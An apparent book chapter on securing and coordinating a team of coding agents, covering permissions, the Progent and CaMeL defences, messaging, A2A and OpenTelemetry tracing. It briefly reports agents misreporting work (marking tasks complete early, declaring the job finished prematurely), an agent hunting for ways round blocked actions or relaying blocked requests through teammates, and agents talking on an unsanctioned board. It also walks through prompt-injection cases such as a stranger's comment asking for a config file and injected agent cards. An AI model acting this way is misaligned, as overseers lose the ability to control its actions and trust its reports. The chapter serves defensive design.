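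Permission prompts from all teammates appear in the lead's session, where a person has to answer them. A developer running four agents therefore gets prompts from all of them, often about work he or she hasn't been following. The study of paid testers suggests that people may check prompts less carefully after answering many of them. Anthropic advises approving common operations before starting the team.

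A Claude Code teammate can start in a read-only planning mode and submit a plan. Claude Code approves the plan automatically, without review by the lead or the user, so asking for a plan first doesn't add a check. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the normal permission checks.

Delegation also makes automatic review harder, because the lead's assignment to a subagent can be mistaken for the user's request. In auto mode, the classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the subagent starts, each action the subagent takes, and its whole record when it finishes. If the last review finds a problem, the lead still receives the subagent's report, but with a warning at the top.

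The date-fix team avoids most of these problems because its agents run in four separate sessions. Each session has its own harness, which can load its own mode, rules and tool list. The reviewer's harness can refuse any tool call that isn't on a short list, while the implementer's can send unusual commands to a model for review.

A platform also needs a rule for agents whose actions are repeatedly blocked. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An unattended run has no user to ask, and in March 2026 Anthropic wrote that such a run ended at that point. According to its current documentation, the agent instead skips the blocked action and continues. Stopping is safer for an unattended team, because an agent that is looking for a way around a limit can otherwise keep looking.

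### Progent: rules about what a call contains

Two research designs from 2025 aim to replace more of the reviewer's judgement with fixed code. The simpler one, Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), is a policy language for tool calls. A policy names a tool, sets conditions on the call's arguments, and allows or forbids calls that meet them. It also sets whether a refusal sends the agent an error message, passes the decision to a person, or stops the run. Progent refuses calls that no policy allows.

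For the tester, a policy might look like this in simplified form:

```yaml
tool:      push_branch
effect:    allow
condition: branch is exactly "tester/date-fix"
otherwise: return an error message to the agent
```

If injected text leads the tester to try to push to the main branch, the model's request includes the argument `branch: main`, the condition fails, and Progent returns an error. This check doesn't depend on detecting the injection, so rewording the injected text doesn't help the attacker.

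Shi and colleagues tested Progent on benchmarks that include AgentDojo, where agents handle email, banking and travel bookings while attackers plant instructions in the data. With suitable policies, the share of successful attacks fell to 0%, and the agents remained about as useful as before. The result depends on how well the policies fit the task, because a policy that permits payments to any recipient also permits payments to the attacker.

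Writing such policies for every job takes work, so Progent can have a model write them from the user's request and update them as the job proceeds. This relies on a model's judgement again, but a model that writes the policy before any agent reads the bug report can't be misled by the report. Updates lose this protection if they rely on what the agents have read since.

Progent suits tools whose arguments have a clear meaning, such as a recipient, an amount or a branch. A shell tool's only argument is the command text, and a condition on that text has the same weakness as a rule against `git push *`.

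### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text can't change

Even when a policy matches every argument correctly, a model that reads untrusted text still chooses the steps. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that takes that choice away from the model. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models with different access.

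A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the tools. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. The privileged model never reads the values that the program handles.

For the date-fix team's lead, the program could look like this:

```python
report = read_issue("date bug")
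case = extract(report, ["input", "region", "expected_date"])
assign("tester", "write a failing test", case)
assign("implementer", "fix the parser", case)
```

Suppose a stranger adds a comment asking for the service's configuration file. The quarantined model reads the comment when it extracts the three fields, but at worst it returns a wrong value, such as an instruction in place of a region. It can't add a fifth line to the program, so the lead never fetches the file.

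Wrong values can still do harm, for instance if the attacker's text supplies the address for an email. The interpreter therefore labels each value with its origin and with who may read it, and passes these labels on to everything computed from the value. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments' labels against a policy. A policy could forbid the lead from putting anything from a private file into the text of a public pull request, even if an agent had summarised it first, whereas an allowlist of hosts can't distinguish text that came from a private file from other text.

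On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. It also used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for). Solving seven percentage points fewer tasks may be acceptable for a company that handles other people's money or mail.

CaMeL would probably hinder a coding team more than it hinders agents on AgentDojo's tasks. Most of those tasks can be planned in advance, while the implementer has to decide what to do next from the output of the last test. If that output counts as untrusted, the model that reads it isn't allowed to choose the next tool. Counting it as trusted would let an attacker who can influence the output influence that choice again. CaMeL therefore suits the lead, whose steps hardly vary, better than the implementer. It also doesn't protect against false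 information that leaves the plan unchanged. For example, a stranger who claims that Spanish customers write the month first could still lead the team to make the wrong fix.

A successor from January 2026, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, proposes deriving the policies with a method that safety engineers use to find hazards in complex systems. Developers first work out which sequences of calls could cause harm, then write rules about the order of tool calls and the flow of data. To let a program enforce these rules, the proposal extends the Model Context Protocol with labels for what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust it. The protection depends on correct labels, so someone other than the tool's vendor should check them.

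### Does a shell make the tool list pointless?

Precise tool permissions seem to fail once an agent has a shell. A reviewer without the file-editing tool may still be able to write to a file with `echo`, and an agent denied `curl` may be able to make the same web request with a line of Python. In its guide to Claude Code, the University of Vermont describes the built-in file tools and the shell as two paths to the same files, and warns that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. Anthropic says that a shell rule isn't a security boundary around the program it names.

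The objection is correct for actions inside the sandbox. Once the implementer can run programs, a list of forbidden commands mainly prevents accidents, because an attacker can choose a form of a command that the list doesn't cover. The list is still useful, since a model that makes a mistake usually writes the ordinary form, which a rule catches.

Tool lists can still limit what the lead and the reviewer do. The lead reads reports, assigns work and opens the pull request, so it needs no shell. Three of the date-fix agents run tests, but only two of them need a general shell. The third, the reviewer, can get a tool called `run_tests` that takes no arguments and always starts the same command. That tool must execute in the reviewer's sandbox for the limit to hold, because it runs whatever code the implementer has written.

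When an agent has a shell, the platform has to enforce limits where a command takes effect. The sandbox checks every attempt to write a file, whether it comes from `echo` or Python, and the proxy checks every push, however the `git push` command is written. If the implementer's sandbox has no route to GitHub's API and the proxy adds no credential for it, the implementer can't write a script to do what the lead's tool for opening pull requests does.

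The same reasoning applies to the tester, which should change only test files. A rule on its editing tool wouldn't stop it from changing other files through its shell. The proxy can instead compare the pushed branch with the original and refuse it if anything outside the test directory has changed. The tester can still damage its own copy of the parser, but the damage doesn't reach the implementer.

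### The team's permission table

Each table entry applies to the agent's own sandbox and branch. "Review" means a second model decides, and "ask" means a person decides.

| Action | Lead | Implementer | Tester | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Edit files | Refuse | Allow | Allow; push only test files | Refuse; code mounted read-only |
| Run the tests | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow, through `run_tests` |
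| Run other shell commands | No shell | Review | Review | No shell |
| Push to its own branch | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Add a new library | Refuse | Ask | Refuse | Refuse |
| Open the pull request | Ask | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A person has to approve or refuse about two actions per job: adding a library, which brings strangers' code into the product, and opening the pull request, which publishes text by an agent that has read a stranger's comments. Neither request comes often enough for the person to start approving it by reflex.

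The agents mustn't be able to change these rules, so each harness loads them from a file outside the sandboxes rather than from the repository that the agents edit.

```yaml
tool_permissions:
  rules:             by role, as in the table; anything unlisted is refused
  stored:            outside the repository and the sandboxes
  enforced_by:       each agent's harness; the proxy checks pushes again
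  reviewing_model:   receives the task and the tool calls, not the tool output
  repeated_refusals: after three in a row, stop the agent and notify a person
```

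## How do agents in a team pass messages and share work?

The date-fix team's `messages` entry is still empty, and the agents can't finish the job until it's filled in. The reviewer can't write on GitHub, so it needs another way to send its comments to the implementer. The tester may have found exactly how the parser fails, but that information stays in its context window until it's shared. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's agent teams, for example, a new teammate gets the project's settings and the lead's assignment but none of the lead's conversation.

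### Four ways to share work

In the simplest pattern, a subagent returns its result to the lead agent that called it, as in the Claude Research system that Ge and colleagues describe. The lead's transcript then contains every request and every result. But if a subagent discovers something that another needs, it can only report the discovery in its result, and the other may have finished by then.

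Direct messages remove that delay. A Claude Code teammate can write to any other teammate by name while both are working. Four agents form six pairs and ten form 45, so a person following a larger team has many more conversations to read. Claude Code has no broadcast, so an agent has to send a separate message to each teammate to reach everyone.

With a shared task list, agents write to the list instead of to each other. One agent adds a task, another claims it, and all of them can see its status. The list shows who is doing each task but contains little about how they are doing it or why.

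Agents can also work in a shared workspace, such as a directory, or update a shared state object, which is a structured record with fields such as `current_commit`. An agent that makes a change doesn't choose who reads it, and other agents may not find out about it. If two agents read the same state object and both write back an updated copy, the second copy erases the first agent's update. A platform can prevent this by giving the object a version number and refusing any write based on an old version.

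| Pattern | Who can write to whom | What the record shows | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result returned to the caller | Caller to subagent, then subagent to caller | The assignment and the answer | How the subagent reached its answer |
| Direct messages | Any member to any other | Sender, recipient and text of each message | Whether the recipient acted on it |
| Shared task list | Any member to the list | Who claimed each task, and its status | Reasons and intermediate findings |
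| Shared workspace or state object | Anyone with write access to anyone with read access | The current contents, and earlier versions if the platform keeps them | Who read which version |

Most teams combine several of these methods. The platform's record is complete only if the agents have no other way to communicate. They may find one, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

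### Free text and fixed fields

A message can be free text, which the receiving model interprets, or follow a schema, a fixed list of fields with a type for each. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* gives a free-text example in which one agent tells another that a database migration has finished, names the new column and adds that it is now safe to build on the main branch. Free text is easy to write and can cover things nobody planned for, but ordinary code can't check it, and the recipient has to guess what "safe" covers.

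If messages follow a schema, the platform can reject a malformed one before any model reads it. In a Claude Code team, agents write to each other in plain text, but requests to shut down or approve a plan are structured messages. When the lead asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate either accepts and exits or refuses with an explanation.

Fixed fields also make it harder to pass injected text between agents, much as CaMeL's extracted values do. If the lead's assignment to the tester can contain only a date string, a region code from a known list and an expected date, it can't carry a stranger's request for the configuration file, though it can still carry a wrong date. Adding even one free-text comment field would let such a request through.

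Schemas also have to keep working through updates. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic kept old and new versions of Claude Research running side by side so that an update wouldn't disrupt agents mid-task. If agents on different versions exchange messages, each message should include its schema version. Otherwise, the recipient could treat a renamed field as missing.

### Mailboxes and tasks in Claude Code

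In a Claude Code team, each agent's mailbox is a JSON file in the user's home directory. When the tester sends the implementer a message, Claude Code adds an entry to the implementer's file, and reports the message as sent only if the write succeeds. If the disk is full or the directory isn't writable, the tester gets an error and can try again or tell the lead.

Claude Code checks every entry when it reads the mailbox file. It reports entries in the wrong format as errors and removes them, but still delivers the valid ones.

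"Sent" therefore means only that the message is in the mailbox, not that the recipient has read, understood or acted on it. A separate feature, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in early August, lets independent Claude Code sessions message each other. In early versions, when a session sent a rapid burst of messages, Claude Code reported them as sent even though the receiving session dropped them. Since version 2.1.236, the sender instead gets a refusal with advice to combine the messages or wait.

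An agent reads messages from other sessions between tool calls, or in a new turn if it was idle, so a message doesn't interrupt a running command. If an implementer agent starts a ten-minute test run and a reviewer agent then reports a fault, the implementer won't see the report until the run ends.

Each task on the task list is pending, in progress or completed, and can depend on other tasks. No agent can claim a pending task until the tasks it depends on are completed. Claude Code then unblocks it automatically. The lead can assign tasks, or teammates can claim the next free one.

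Two teammates that finish at the same moment may both read that a task is pending. Without a lock, each could claim it, and both would do the work. Claude Code prevents this race by locking a file during a claim, so the second teammate has to wait and then finds the task taken.

The mailboxes are less useful as a record because they sit inside the team's directory, which Claude Code removes when the session ends. The task list and session transcripts stay on disk for as long as the user's settings allow. Someone who investigates later would have to reconstruct the conversation from the transcripts.

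### The date bug in eight messages

The date-fix team's harnesses run outside the sandboxes, so the company can give each harness a tool for sending messages and connect the harnesses through its own small service. The containers then need no network route to one another. Claude Code's own messaging wouldn't connect the team if each session ran inside its own container, because sessions on one machine find each other through files on disk. Anthropic notes that a session in a container and one on the host can't reach each other because they have access to different files.

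The lead begins by creating five tasks: write the test, fix the parser, run the full suite, review the change and open the pull request. Fixing depends on the test, the suite and the review both depend on the fix, and the pull request depends on both of those. A run could then go like this:

| No. | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead | Tester | Input 03/04/2026, region Spain, expected 3 April |
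| 2 | Tester | Implementer | The test is in commit `4e1a`; it fails with 4 March |
| 3 | Implementer | Lead | Accounts without a region: (a) keep month first, or (b) day first? |
| 4 | Lead | Implementer | (a) |
| 5 | Implementer | Tester, reviewer | The fix is in commit `9c20` |
| 6 | Tester | Lead | `9c20` passes the full suite |
| 7 | Reviewer | Implementer | `9c20` ignores region codes in lower case |
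| 8 | Implementer | Tester, reviewer | The corrected fix is in commit `d07f` |

In message 3, the implementer asks the lead to choose between two options, whereas a subagent that can only return a result would have had to guess or stop. The lead can answer with one letter, so it can't pass on a stranger's text along with its decision.

After message 8, the list still shows the full suite as completed, but that result is for commit `9c20`. If the lead relied only on the list, it could open a pull request with untested code. The messages prevent this because each one includes a commit ID. The lead should open the pull request only when a test result and an approval have the same commit ID, which the harness can check.

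### When a task never gets marked complete

Suppose the tester writes its test, pushes it and stops without updating the task list. The implementer's task depends on the tester's, so it stays blocked even though the test is ready. Anthropic lists this as a known limitation of agent teams. Teammates sometimes fail to mark tasks as completed, which blocks dependent tasks.

When a Claude Code teammate stops, the lead automatically gets a notification with the teammate's final answer, or with the error text if a failed model call ended its turn. The lead can compare this with the task list and ask the teammate to update the status. Anthropic also advises users to check whether the work is done and correct the status by hand, which works only if someone is watching.

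For an unattended team, a company can write a hook that Claude Code runs whenever a teammate is about to go idle. The hook can send feedback and keep the teammate working. The date-fix team's hook could check whether the agent's branch has a new commit while its claimed task is still open. A second hook can catch the opposite error, where an agent marks a task as complete before finishing it, by refusing the change. Both hooks rely on evidence that code can check instead of the model's memory. They should stop after a few attempts and notify a person, because a faulty condition could otherwise keep an agent busy indefinitely.

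According to Anthropic, the lead also sometimes declares too early that the team is finished, or starts on a teammate's task instead of waiting.

### When two agents edit the same file

The lock used to claim a task doesn't protect source files. Suppose the tester and the implementer share a directory and both want to add a test to `test_dates.py`. The implementer reads the file, the tester saves a new test, and the implementer then saves its own version based on the older text. This erases the tester's test, and neither agent gets an error. The full suite may still pass because the missing test no longer runs.

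Anthropic recommends dividing an agent team's work so that each teammate owns a different set of files. This works only if the lead divides the work well and the teammates keep to their own files. Claude Code doesn't offer isolation for teammates, so if the lead requests it when starting an agent, Claude Code starts an ordinary subagent instead.

The date-fix agents' separate branches already prevent such silent overwrites, and the proxy's check on the tester's pushes enforces an ownership rule even if the tester doesn't cooperate. The implementer should change the test directory only when it merges the tester's branch.

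A platform could also let agents reserve files before editing them. Each reservation would need an expiry time, because an agent whose harness crashed would otherwise keep its files locked. Reservations still wouldn't catch conflicts between changes in different files.

### A known sender can still lack authority

Suppose the lead sends the implementer this message: "The user has approved the new date library. Go ahead and add it." The message is authentic, but the lead can't approve a new library because the team's rules reserve that decision for a person. The lead may be mistaken about the user's approval, or it may be repeating a sentence from the public bug report.

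Identity and authority therefore need separate checks. The platform can establish identity by having each harness add its agent's name to every message, outside the text that the model writes. Authority depends on what the sender is requesting, so the recipient has to check the request against its own rules.

Claude Code tells the receiving agent that a message came from another Claude session and not from the user. A teammate can't answer a permission prompt or give consent on the user's behalf. If Claude Code refuses a teammate an action, that teammate may not get round the refusal by passing the request to another teammate. If a message asks for something the recipient isn't allowed to do, the recipient's usual permission prompt appears.

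In auto mode, the classifier that reviews tool calls also reviews every message and can block it before Claude Code delivers it. The classifier treats a relayed claim of user approval as untrusted input. Without this rule, an agent could pass off its own request for permission as the user's approval by sending it through another agent.

Claude Code enforces some of these limits in code and others only through instructions to the model. In code, it delivers a command such as `/compact` in another session's message as plain text, so the command doesn't run. But it only instructs the receiving model never to change permission settings because another session asked, and the sending model not to ask another session for an action that was blocked in its own. A model can fail to follow these instructions, which is another reason to store the team's permission rules outside the sandboxes.

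A message may also fail to identify the agent that sent it. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code restricts a session's inbox to the same operating-system user. This keeps out other people on a shared machine, but it doesn't establish which of the user's agents sent a message. When a subagent writes to another session, the message arrives under the name of the subagent's session, and only the text identifies the subagent. Any reply goes to the main conversation of the subagent's session.

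By default, Claude Code also compares the two sessions' permission modes. A session that skips permission prompts holds each incoming message until a person approves it, unless the sender identifies itself as also skipping prompts. A session that uses prompts holds only messages from senders that skip them. This precaution is sensible, but it can stall an unattended team, because a session without a terminal can't show the approval dialog and by default drops a held message after five minutes. The company therefore has to decide in advance which sessions accept messages.

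Two agents can also keep each other busy by answering every reply with another. For messages between sessions, Claude Code limits how often one sender's messages get through, drops identical messages that arrive close together, and queues at most 50 for the model to read. It tells the sender when it drops a message and advises against resending it right away.

### Agent2Agent: delegating to someone else's agent

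In the examples so far, one company controls both ends of every message. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for messages between agents run by different companies. For example, the date-fix team's lead could use it to request a security check from another firm's agent. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes version 1.0, released in March 2026, as the first stable version. In August 2026, as A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced, the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after MCP.

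MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool or a data source, and A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a two-part guide for developers, explains the difference by what the caller can see. A2A assumes that the caller can't see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. The caller gets four kinds of object. An Agent Card describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A message contains text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, and an artifact is what the task produces.

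For the security check, the lead's harness would fetch the other firm's card from a fixed path on that firm's website and choose the first connection method listed there that both sides support. It would then send the changed code in a message. The other agent could answer at once, or create a task and return its identifier. By default, the call doesn't return until the task ends or needs something from the caller. For a long check, the harness should turn off this waiting and follow the task by requesting its state, keeping a stream open or registering a web address for notifications.

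These notifications can arrive twice, because A2A requires at least one delivery attempt and permits duplicates. The lead's harness should check whether it has already handled a task before acting on a notification.

A task in Claude Code's task list can be in one of three states, while an A2A task can be in one of nine. Four of the nine are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. Another four cover tasks that are submitted, working, waiting for more input or waiting for authorisation, and the last is a placeholder that means "unspecified". The extra states help with stuck tasks because the caller can tell whether an agent is still working or needs an answer, provided the agent reports its state correctly. Version 1.0 of A2A also added a way for callers to list their tasks, so a harness that loses a task's identifier in a crash can find the task again.

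According to Ghumare, a task gains no authority just by entering the state where it waits for authorisation, and a credential supplied for one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. If the waiting agent is working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain to someone who can approve it. The credential should take a separate route, because otherwise every agent along the chain could read it.

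Security researchers who have analysed A2A warn against trusting an agent's description of itself without checking it. Ghumare reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, listed forged agent cards and weak checks on servers' identities among the leading risks. He also reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks described cards that imitate a trusted agent's card but lead to a different address, and cards whose descriptions contain injected instructions for the model that reads them. These analyses cover possible attacks and don't measure how often models are deceived. The same reasoning applies inside a team, where each agent also reads text that another model wrote.

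Version 1.0 lets an agent's owner sign its card. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents this as a way to verify identity cryptographically. Ghumare is rightly more careful. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. The caller still has to find out who holds the key and decide whether to give that organisation work.

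A2A also leaves the choice of agent to the caller. It has no standard registry, and an agent's card describes its skills only by name, tags and examples, so the company has to use a model or its own routing table to match tasks to agents.

The date-fix team doesn't need A2A. The company owns all four agents and wants to see what each one did. A2A is built for agents that don't expose their internal workings, so it doesn't help with that.

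### Proving that a team can't get stuck

After message 5, the implementer waits for the reviewer without knowing whether it will receive comments or an approval. If the reviewer reports its approval only to the lead, the implementer keeps waiting. Testing may not reveal this fault, because the team works whenever the reviewer sends comments. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language in which such faults can't occur.

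A message sequence chart is a diagram of one run. Each participant has a vertical line, its own steps appear on that line in order, and arrows between the lines are messages. The language describes a set of such runs in a single program for the whole team. The second half of the date-fix job might look like this, slightly simplified:

```text
msg Implementer(commit) -> Reviewer(commit)
act Reviewer: (ok, comments) = review(commit)
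while (not ok)@Reviewer do {
  msg Reviewer(comments) -> Implementer(comments)
  act Implementer: commit = revise(commit, comments)
  msg Implementer(commit) -> Reviewer(commit)
  act Reviewer: (ok, comments) = review(commit)
} exit {
  msg Reviewer(commit) -> Lead(commit)
}
act Lead: link = open_pull_request(commit)
```

Each `act` line is a model call, a tool call or a human decision, and the language guarantees nothing about the result. The `@Reviewer` after the condition means only the reviewer decides whether the loop continues.

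A procedure called projection turns this program into a separate one for each agent, keeping the steps in which that agent takes part. It also adds control messages. At the start of each round, the reviewer tells every other agent that appears in the loop or its exit, here the implementer and the lead, whether there will be another round. The implementer therefore knows when to stop waiting. The tester receives no such message because it has no part in the loop.

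Bollig and colleagues prove two things about the result. The first is that the separate programs do what the team's program describes. Every run that the team's program allows can happen, and every complete run of the separate programs, once the control messages are removed, is one that the team's program allows. The second is freedom from deadlock:

$$\text{for every partial run } M \text{ there is a complete run } M' \text{ with } M \preceq M'$$

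A partial run $M$ lists what each agent has done so far, and $M \preceq M'$ means that $M'$ begins with exactly those steps for every agent. So the team still has a way to finish, whatever point it has reached. Bollig and colleagues checked both proofs with the proof assistant Lean 4.

The proofs assume that the sender and recipient of each message agree on the number and types of its fields, that each channel delivers messages in the order they were sent and never fills up, and that every loop eventually ends. A reviewer that always finds something to criticise would break the last assumption unless the program limited the number of rounds. The guarantee covers only the order of messages, so if a model call never returns, the team keeps waiting. Bollig and colleagues leave time limits to future work.

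The proofs also don't show that the work is correct. In a small test, six older models had to write such programs themselves to split a calculation among three workers. Three models never produced a valid program, with up to eight attempts per run. The other three produced 28 valid programs, which all ran to the end, but only 22 gave the correct number. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid program on the first attempt in all ten of its runs, but four of those programs returned a wrong answer.

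For the date-fix team, the approach would solve the problem of finished tasks not being marked complete, because the next step starts when the action returns and no model has to update a list. The language can also require a person's approval before the lead opens the pull request, and projection preserves that order.

The drawback is that agents can send only the messages that the program provides for. If nobody foresaw the implementer's question about accounts without a region, the implementer would have no way to ask it and would have to guess. The company could therefore fix the order of the five tasks in code and give the agents a separate channel for questions.

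### The team's messages

The team's entry combines a fixed order of work with a limited form of direct messages:

```yaml
messages:
  transport:   message service outside the sandboxes, connected to the harnesses
  sender:      added by the sending agent's harness, never taken from the text
  format:      fixed fields; free text only in questions and review comments
  lead_output: no free text to other agents, because the lead reads the public report
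  task_order:  test, fix, then full suite and review, then pull request
  completion:  harness checks that the named commit exists before it closes a task
  pull_request: only when a test result and an approval name the same commit
  authority:   no message counts as approval; the recipient's own rules apply
  stuck_tasks: notify a person after 30 minutes without progress
  record:      every message in the session log, including refused ones
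```

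## How are model calls and tool calls traced?

The last empty entry in the date-fix team's file is `traces`. Each of the four sessions already keeps a log, but to find out why a job took twenty minutes, or which agent used most of the budget, someone would have to read all four logs and guess how they fit together. A trace arranges the operations of all four agents in one timed structure.

### What to record about one model call

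Suppose a customer complains in six months that the new parser misreads a date, and a developer looks up the model call that produced the faulty line. The developer needs to know which model ran and its settings, input and output.

Many tools export this information in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how programs record and send traces, measurements and logs. Anthropic's Agent SDK can do so, and Managed Agents gained the option as a public beta in October 2026, as reported by Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*. The project also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for the fields. For a single model call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers most of what the developer needs:

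| Information | Field | Recorded by default, if available |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes |
| Settings | For example `gen_ai.request.temperature` | Yes |
| Instructions and input | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` | No |
| Output, including requested tool calls | `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
| Tools offered to the model | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | No |
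| Tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Yes |
| Time | Start and end of the span | Yes |
| Error, and why the model stopped | `error.type`, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Yes |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Yes, on the agent's own span |

The requested and returned model names can differ because a provider may answer a request for `gpt-4` with a dated version such as `gpt-4-0613`. The stop reason can indicate a problem even when the call returns no error. A value of `length` means the model reached its output limit, so the function it was writing may be incomplete.

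OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* puts the agent's name on a separate span for the agent's work, not among the fields for a model call, so a developer has to follow the link from the call to that span to see which agent made it. It also has no tool-call field for the permission rule that allowed the call, which an auditor would need. The team has to add its own fields for that rule and for the harness's version.

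### The date-fix job as a trace

Besides its name, times and fields, a span has its own identifier, the identifier of its trace and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. Trace viewers use the parent identifiers to draw the spans as a tree.

OpenTelemetry calls a model call `chat`, a tool call `execute_tool`, a piece of work by one agent `invoke_agent` and a whole job `invoke_workflow`. It has no operation for a message between agents, but a message can appear as a call to a messaging tool. In a similar example from Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a research agent hands over to a writing agent through a tool call, and the writing agent's span sits beneath that call.

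Suppose the date-fix job goes smoothly, so the implementer has no question and the reviewer finds no fault. An agent's turn ends when it sends a message. The numbers on the right count the model calls, and the model's name, which normally follows `chat`, is left out:

```text
invoke_workflow date-fix
└─ invoke_agent lead
   ├─ chat                                                     1
   ├─ execute_tool read_issue
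   ├─ chat                                                     2
   └─ execute_tool send_message (to tester)
      └─ invoke_agent tester
         ├─ chat                                               3
         ├─ execute_tool edit_file
         ├─ execute_tool shell (run the new test, push)
         ├─ chat                                               4
         └─ execute_tool send_message (to implementer)
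            └─ invoke_agent implementer
               ├─ chat                                         5
               ├─ execute_tool read_file
               ├─ chat                                         6
               ├─ execute_tool edit_file
               ├─ execute_tool shell (run the tests, push)
               ├─ chat                                         7
               └─ execute_tool send_message (to tester, reviewer)
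                  ├─ invoke_agent tester
                  │  ├─ chat                                   8
                  │  ├─ execute_tool shell (full suite)
                  │  ├─ chat                                   9
                  │  └─ execute_tool send_message (to lead)
                  └─ invoke_agent reviewer
                     ├─ chat                                  10
                     ├─ execute_tool read_changes
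                     ├─ chat                                  11
                     └─ execute_tool send_message (to lead)
                        └─ invoke_agent lead
                           ├─ chat                            12
                           └─ execute_tool open_pull_request
```

The lead agent's first turn ends within seconds, even though the rest of the job is nested under it in the trace, because a span can end before its child spans do.

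The lead's second turn depends on both the tester's result and the reviewer's approval, but a span can have only one parent. The reviewer's message arrived last, so it becomes the parent, and the lead's harness adds a span link (a reference to another related span) for the tester's message. Without the link, the lead would appear to have opened the pull request without waiting for a test result.

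A person has to approve the pull request, so `open_pull_request` may well be the longest span in the trace. Unless the harness times the wait for approval separately, it looks like a slow response from GitHub.

### What the job cost

In this example, the 12 model calls use 180,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. At an assumed price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the job costs

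$$\frac{180{,}000 \times \$4 + 12{,}000 \times \$20}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.72 + \$0.24 = \$0.96$$

before any discount for caching. Input dominates because the harness sends an agent's conversation so far with every call. If each call leads back to a named agent, the company can also split the bill:

| Agent | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 3 | 20,000 | 1,000 | $0.10 |
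| Tester | 4 | 60,000 | 4,000 | $0.32 |
| Implementer | 3 | 65,000 | 6,000 | $0.38 |
| Reviewer | 2 | 35,000 | 1,000 | $0.16 |

The query that calculates this sum should count only the model calls. OpenTelemetry also recommends token counts on `invoke_agent` spans, so adding up every span could count the same tokens twice and give a total of $1.92.

Caching can also make a cost estimate wrong. Providers often charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored, and OpenTelemetry's input total includes those cached tokens. If 120,000 of the 180,000 input tokens came from a cache at a tenth of the normal price, the job would cost about $0.53, ignoring any charge for filling the cache. Adding the cached tokens to the total, instead of separating them out, would count them twice and give a cost based on 300,000 input tokens.

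OpenTelemetry's fields for a model call include token counts but not prices, so the company needs a dated price list for each model to calculate the cost. Some tools calculate it themselves. For example, Docker's agent software records a cost with each model call, according to Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing*.

### Field names that still change

Of the fields in the table above, OpenTelemetry marks only `error.type` as stable. All names that begin with `gen_ai` are still in development and do change. Greptime (2026) lists revisions in five consecutive versions. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Version 1.41 introduced `invoke_workflow` and split `invoke_agent` into separate span kinds for remote agents and agents in the caller's own process. After a name changes, a report that searches for the old one may find nothing and show a cost of zero.

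In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to a separate repository so they could develop at their own pace. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the repository had no official release as of August 21. Existing tools are supposed to keep sending names from version 1.36 or earlier until a user opts in to newer ones, so two agents in one team can use different names for the same thing.

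Products also implement the standard differently. Sentry labels every model call `gen_ai.request`, which isn't in OpenTelemetry's list of operations. Redpanda, a data-streaming company, reports that some models return a reply as a list of blocks, so a tool that copies the reply unchanged records a list where the conventions expect plain text.

The conventions take considerable upkeep, but a private format would need just as much, so the date-fix team is better off choosing one version of the conventions for all four harnesses and noting it in each trace. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how much engineering time each new agent framework takes, and the project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the code. A tool called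 Weaver checks the resulting traces against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the pull request.

### How the identifier travels between agents

Within one process, a tracing library can keep track of which span is the parent. The date-fix team has four harnesses in separate sessions, so the identifiers have to travel with the messages. A web standard called Trace Context puts them in a single line named `traceparent`:

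```text
00-6f2a91c05be84d37a1f0c4e2986b7d15-3b9e07d4c1a852f6-01
```

The `traceparent` header begins with two digits for the format's version, followed by a long trace ID, a shorter parent span ID, and two digits that indicate whether the caller is recording the trace. Web services use the same header to connect a click in a browser to the work it starts on a server, as in Sentry's *You don’t need to pick one*.

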